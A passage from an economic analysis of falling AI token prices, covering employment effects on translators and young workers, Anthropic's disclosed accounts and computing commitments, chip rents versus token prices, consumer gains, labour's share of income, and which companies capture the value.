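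The huge increase in translated text did little for translators because a machine can translate a page without human work. By contrast, the weavers Bessen studied kept their jobs for a century because every extra yard of cloth still needed some of their time. Where people still check machine translations, they are paid for less time per word than before.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Translators are a small occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), now updated to June 2026, uses payroll data from American firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

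Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers. The study finds no general loss of jobs, as total employment at the firms studied rose about 6% and grew about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

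Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying off more of them. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have the AI model Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly work through tasks with it. This fits the support study, in which a tool that advised agents made beginners much more productive. A bot that answers the easy questions itself takes away the work beginners would have learned from.

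Three of the study's own checks weaken the link with AI. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, or graduates' prospects may have worsened for other reasons. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal, although they have since fallen about 17 points below that level. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero.

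### Why a Danish study found no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard's revision of their Danish study, again finds no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, though it now rules out only average effects larger than 2%. It covers the period up to December 2024 and compares people and workplaces that took up chatbots with similar ones that didn't, in occupations that include customer support. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots.

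Work changed even though pay and hours didn't. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have moved to another occupation, often a better-paid one, but too few had done so to raise average pay.

The American and Danish studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose that in one industry 1,000 people work for companies that adopt AI and 1,000 for companies that don't. The adopters need 20% fewer staff for the same amount of work, lower their prices and attract customers from their rivals.

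| | Work before | Work after | Staff before | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with AI | 1,000 | 1,125 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Companies without AI | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |

Staff numbers fall by 10% in both groups, so comparing the two would show no effect, even though AI removed 200 jobs. Comparing this industry with a less exposed one would show the loss, but it would also attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hurt the industry in those years. Companies may also stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon.

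Another difference is that the Danish records end in 2024, before agents could finish long tasks on their own, while the American records run 18 months longer. Neither study's main results would show much of what happened to freelance translators, because the Danish survey left translators out and the American analysis counts only full-time employees, in a sample with few small firms.

None of these studies isolates the effect of price. Employers everywhere could buy the same models on the same day at about the same list prices. Autor and colleagues had the same problem with computers. ChatGPT's release changed what machines could do and how easy they were to use, as well as what they cost. Google Translate stayed free, so the studies of it measure the effect of better quality and easier access.

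A better test would compare employers whose work uses many tokens per dollar of wages with employers whose work uses few, before and after a sudden price cut. OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 would be a good candidate, but the American payroll data end in June. In customer support, that cut saved about 5 cents on the conversation priced above. That is about 3% of the $1.50 that three minutes of an American agent's time costs, but more than a tenth of the 40 cents for an outsourced agent. If price alone affects support jobs, the effect should appear first in the countries where those jobs pay least.

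## Who keeps the gains

When tokens get cheaper, the gains may go to the user, to the worker whose time is freed, or to one of the companies that supply the AI. Those companies usually include the application's maker, the developer of the model, the cloud provider that runs it and the chipmaker.

### One dollar and four companies

Companies that build applications on someone else's model often keep little of what customers pay. In 2025 the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners put gross margins at about 25% for the fastest-growing AI start-ups it studied and about 60% for a steadier group. Tunguz, in *so you want to sell inference*, discusses how a company that resells tokens can keep 30 points of margin.

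The table uses that 30% to show where a customer's dollar goes if tokens are the application company's only direct cost. The model company is Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when computing took 58% of revenue. The cloud provider is AWS, which had an operating margin of 35% in 2025. The chip maker is Nvidia, with a gross margin of 73%, the middle of the mid-2026 range given in *market structure*, a page on an unsigned website.

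| Company | Receives | Pays out | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $1.00 | 70 cents for tokens | 30 cents |
| Model company | 70 cents | 41 cents for computing | 29 cents |
| Cloud provider | 41 cents | 21 cents for chips and servers, 5 cents for other costs | 14 cents |
| Chip maker | 21 cents | 6 cents for manufacturing and parts | 15 cents |

The last column mixes different kinds of margin. The model company must still pay staff and other costs out of its 29 cents, and based on Anthropic's third-quarter results, it would lose 2 cents. The cloud provider's 14 cents is profit after staff costs. Nvidia's margin after all costs and tax was 56%, which would leave it 12 of its 21 cents.

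The chip maker's share is the roughest number. It assumes that every server contains Nvidia chips, though Amazon and Google also use their own. It also assumes that equipment makes up 80% of the cloud provider's costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives 80% as equipment's share of the cost of building a data centre, but a cloud provider has many other expenses.

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That profit was nearly four times Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

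That money can't all have come from people buying AI. Dubach puts capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at $230 billion in the third quarter, more than 13 times Anthropic's revenue. Much of Nvidia's profit comes from companies buying chips to serve customers they expect to have later. If those customers don't arrive, the companies that bought the chips will bear the loss, because Nvidia will already have been paid.

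### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings before its November 2026 share sale are the most detailed accounts any large model company has published. The revenue, computing and operating figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026), or are calculated from them by subtraction.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
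|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

These computing costs include training and research as well as answering customers. For the first half of the year, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion against revenue of $16.28 billion. That is a gross margin of 85%. Total computing over the same six months was about $8.9 billion, so at least $6.5 billion of it went on something other than serving the customers who brought in the revenue. (Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, which is more than the total, so that figure probably includes other research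 costs.)

The 85% gross margin may also overstate Anthropic's profitability. More than 40% of revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) notes that Anthropic records these sales at the full price the customer pays. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the filing doesn't disclose how much each cloud company receives. If the clouds kept a fifth of those sales and Anthropic counted that as a selling expense, subtracting it from gross profit would lower the gross margin to about 77%.

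Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It spent $5 billion on this short-term computing, about half its computing bill. The other cause was a noncash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations.

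The donation charge seems to matter more than the company suggested. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. The effect of expensive computing shows up in the adjusted margin, which fell from 19% to 15% and excludes donations and share-based pay. If short-term capacity cost 48% more than long-term capacity, the premium came to $1.6 billion, or nearly ten points of margin.

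Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced growth by about a tenth. Anthropic released the lower-priced Opus 5.5 eight days before the third quarter ended, so most of the effect of that price cut will come in the fourth quarter.

Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is unrelated to selling tokens. Anthropic had borrowed money under notes that convert into shares. When its valuation rose, so did the amount it owed those investors, and under accounting rules it had to record that increase as a loss.

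### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, about half the total before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of the total carries termination rights or conditions that partners must first meet, such as finding finance or finishing a building. But Tully finds that 70% of the combined $630 billion value of seven large infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable.

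Next year's $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at the third-quarter pace. If that were its whole computing bill, Anthropic would need $120 billion in revenue to keep computing at 58% of revenue, as it was that quarter. Sacra estimates that sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

Strauss and O'Reilly compare this business with an airline that leases its planes. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead and pays whether or not customers use it. Usage-based sales were 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A 20% price cut on those sales, with no increase in use, would have cost about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, more than the adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion. With a demand elasticity of one, revenue would have stayed the same, but Anthropic would have needed computing for 25% more tokens.

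Reported profits will also become harder to compare over time. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, which it records more like investments. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report the number of tokens they process and the revenue and cost per token, as American oil producers do for barrels. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a fall in margin came from cheaper tokens, more expensive chips or idle capacity.

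### Why chip rents rose while token prices fell

In November 2026 Tunguz reported that the cost of renting a GPU from specialist cloud companies had risen 48% in a year. One of them, CoreWeave, was raising prices by 30 to 50% when customers renewed their leases. Over much of the same period, the average price Ramp's customers paid for tokens fell sharply.

The two can move in opposite directions because a chip-hour doesn't produce a fixed number of tokens:

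cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a company sells a million tokens for $1 and spends 40 cents renting the chips, a margin of 60%. Then competition halves the token price, and chip rents rise by 48%.

| Tokens per chip-hour | Chip cost per million tokens | Margin at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59 cents | −18% |
| Twice as many | 30 cents | 41% |
| Three times as many | 20 cents | 61% |
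| Five times as many | 12 cents | 76% |

The company has to get about three times as many tokens out of each rented hour to keep its old margin. It can do so with newer chips, smaller models, more cached input, and software that sends easy questions to cheap models. Tunguz thinks these savings lower the cost of a token faster than rising rents increase it.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that the economics of the industry are "underwater" and getting worse. The two price trends can't establish that, because they show the direction of costs and prices but not their level, and they leave out how many tokens a chip-hour produces. Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, including computing for research. The claim that the economics are getting worse has more support, since the figure was $2.08 three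 months earlier.

Rents rose because companies wanted more chips than were available. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, saying in July that the company would be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027. This shortage is better evidence of growing demand for computing than any count of tokens, but the Jevons paradox may explain only part of that growth. At Anthropic, most of the computing in the first half of 2026 didn't serve paying customers, so much of the demand that raised rents may come from companies competing to train better models. They would probably have done that whatever happened to token prices.

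Higher rents reach sellers at different times. A company with a three-year contract keeps paying the old rate until the contract ends, while one that needs more capacity next month pays the new rate. Rising rents therefore favour model companies that correctly predicted their demand a year or two ago, and hurt those that grew faster than they had planned, as Anthropic did.

Margins also depend on how much of its computing a company sells rather than uses itself, according to 22V Research (2026). The firm expects Anthropic to sell a larger share as its need for training levels off. If Anthropic had raised its third-quarter sales by 25% by moving chips from research to customers, while its computing costs stayed at $9.9 billion, those costs would have fallen from 58% to 47% of revenue.

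### Whether investors are paying for cheap tokens

People who think AI prices are subsidised usually point to OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of sales. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, which supplies most of OpenAI's computing.

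To break even without growth, OpenAI would have to raise its prices 2.6-fold, even if no customers left. In that case, much of the benefit that users seem to get from cheap tokens would be a subsidy from shareholders, which would end when they stopped covering the losses.

The reply is that AI companies spend most of their money building the next model, and that serving the current one is profitable. Palazzolo cites Anthropic's gross margin to make this case in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 14-fold. That implies a cost of about $1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion in early 2025, so serving customers cost 88 cents per dollar of revenue then and 15 cents a year later.

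By those figures, Anthropic's customers paid close to cost for tokens in early 2025, but not in 2026. The serving costs published by Google and DeepSeek, described earlier, support this.

The weak part of the reply is its assumption that training the next model is optional. A company can stop training new models only if its customers don't mind using the old ones, and the most used models on OpenRouter changed completely during 2025. If a model has to be replaced within a year, the cost of building it belongs in the price of its tokens almost as much as the cost of electricity does. Anthropic's prices easily covered its total computing bill in the first half of 2026, which was 55% of revenue. OpenAI's prices in 2025 fell far short of covering its bill.

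The size of the subsidy depends on the seller and the year, and probably on the product. Free chatbots and heavy users of flat-rate subscriptions can cost a company more than they bring in, even when its per-token sales make money.

### What users gain

Consumer surplus from a price cut has a simple formula when the elasticity is one:

gain = spending × ln(old price ÷ new price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a company spends $1 million a year on tokens and keeps spending that much after the price halves, it gains about $690,000 a year.

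Ramp's customers paid 41% less per token in September 2026 than in March, which by the formula is worth 53 cents for each dollar they spend. Anthropic's sales were running at about $65 billion a year in July. If 79% of that was usage-based and prices for all those customers fell as much as they did on Ramp, their gain would be about $27 billion a year. This figure is rough because large customers already had discounts, and some of the fall in the average price came from buying cheaper models, which may be worth less to them.

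This method can't measure the gains of people who use chatbots for free, since they spend nothing. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) instead offered American adults a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment, and varied the payment to find the least they would accept. The average was $98 a month. With about 82 million American users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of revenue for the main AI companies in the United States.

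Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual value at $172 billion by early 2026 and found that the value to the median user had tripled in a year. The total grew more slowly. The median can triple without the average doing so if ordinary users start to value AI nearly as much as enthusiasts already did.

People tend to name large sums when asked how much money they would accept to give something up. They usually want more for a thing they have than they would pay to get it, and what they can afford doesn't limit their answers. In an earlier study of the same kind, Brynjolfsson, Collis and a colleague found that the median American would want $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, which is more than a quarter of the median household's income and far more than most people would pay for a search engine. The answers also depend on what people think they would do instead.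 Someone who imagines losing every chatbot will ask for much more than someone who would lose only ChatGPT and could switch to Gemini.

The $98 is the value of having AI at all, including better models. Lower token prices contributed by making it possible to offer the service for free. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a free user's tokens cost about 4 cents a month. Even if the survey overstates users' gains tenfold, a free user gains more than 200 times what those tokens cost.

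This would be typical of inventions, since Nordhaus found that innovators have kept only a few per cent of the value they created. But the ratio of $97 billion to $7 billion compares a survey answer with revenue, not profit.

### Labour's share

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which their share falls below half. Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in a country, so the rest went to profits, rent, interest, the self-employed, taxes on production and covering wear on buildings and equipment.

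Workers' share of income was falling long before language models existed, from about 58% in 1970 to about 53% in the early 2010s. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions, the growth of very large companies and earlier kinds of automation, but they still disagree about how much each contributed.

The sums involved also don't fit an explanation based on AI alone. One percentage point of American income is about $320 billion a year. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $105 billion a year, some of it from abroad. Companies that replace staff with AI may save more than they pay for it, but the evidence on jobs so far is a fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations, and young workers earn a small part of total pay.

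AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. Suppose a country earns $100, of which employees receive $50.50. If a chip maker's profits then rise by $2, labour's share drops from 50.5% to 49.5%, although nobody's pay has changed. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia makes a profit of about $260 billion a year, which would be 0.8% of American income if all of it counted there. Data centres can also lower labour's share, because their servers lose their value within a few years and that loss counts as income that doesn't go to workers.

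Some of the income that moves from pay to profits comes back to employees who own shares, directly or through pensions. But richer households own most shares, so this does little to help a translator whose rates have halved.

### What decides the split

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that AI companies are wrong to bet that whoever has the most capable model will collect the value. Because customers can switch models instantly and each supplier is a monopolist in its own layer, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the gains to go to the businesses above and below the model companies in the supply chain.

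*Up the Stack* similarly describes a commodity trap, in which models are much alike, customers can easily switch between them, and sellers can change their prices at any time. For example, Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own contract-review tool. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it would lose a lot of revenue if a few of them did the same.

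Software that chooses a model for each request makes switching even easier, because the customer doesn't have to decide anything. A seller that raises its price loses work.

However, Anthropic's 85% gross margin is higher than a commodity seller would earn, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Tunguz's comparison of models in August 2026 suggests how high margins can coexist with commodity competition. The most expensive group cost 13 times as much as the cheapest for about a fifth more measured capability, and some buyers paid it. A middle group offered 96% of the most expensive group's capability for about 40% of its cost. The best model can earn a high margin while it is clearly the best, but by August its lead was small.

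Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for ordinary work, but their makers keep very little. Dubach cites a survey in which these models handled 19% of companies' tokens and received 4% of the spending, so a token on an open-weight model cost about a fifth as much as one on a closed model. Six leading Chinese AI companies, most of which publish their models, together took in about $11 billion a year, a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. DeepSeek, whose prices alarmed investors in 2025, accounted for about $1 billion of that. Most of the benefit goes to companies that use the models. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it keeps its customers and the money it would otherwise have paid a model company.

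Controlling the customer relationship may matter more than owning the model. A company that already buys everything through Amazon can add Claude to the same bill, and can replace it with another model just as easily. Google is unusual because it designs chips, rents them out, trains its own models and has billions of users. It also invests in Anthropic, competes with it directly and is one of its largest suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $121 billion for Google's hosting, so Google earns money even when customers choose Claude over Gemini.

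Model companies are trying to make it harder for customers to leave. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, and it sells tools that connect Claude to a company's files and other software. A firm that has built its work around those tools will find it harder to switch than one that only sends and receives text. A firm that takes the discount pays less for tokens but will have less bargaining power later.

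The chip makers' share depends on chips staying scarce. Suppose new factories and data centres bring chip rents down by a third, and a model company's computing costs drop from 58 to 39 cents per dollar of sales. If customers can choose among several models of the same quality, competition will probably force the company to pass on most of those 19 cents as lower prices. If its model is clearly better, or customers are locked in by their contracts and tools, the company can keep the money.
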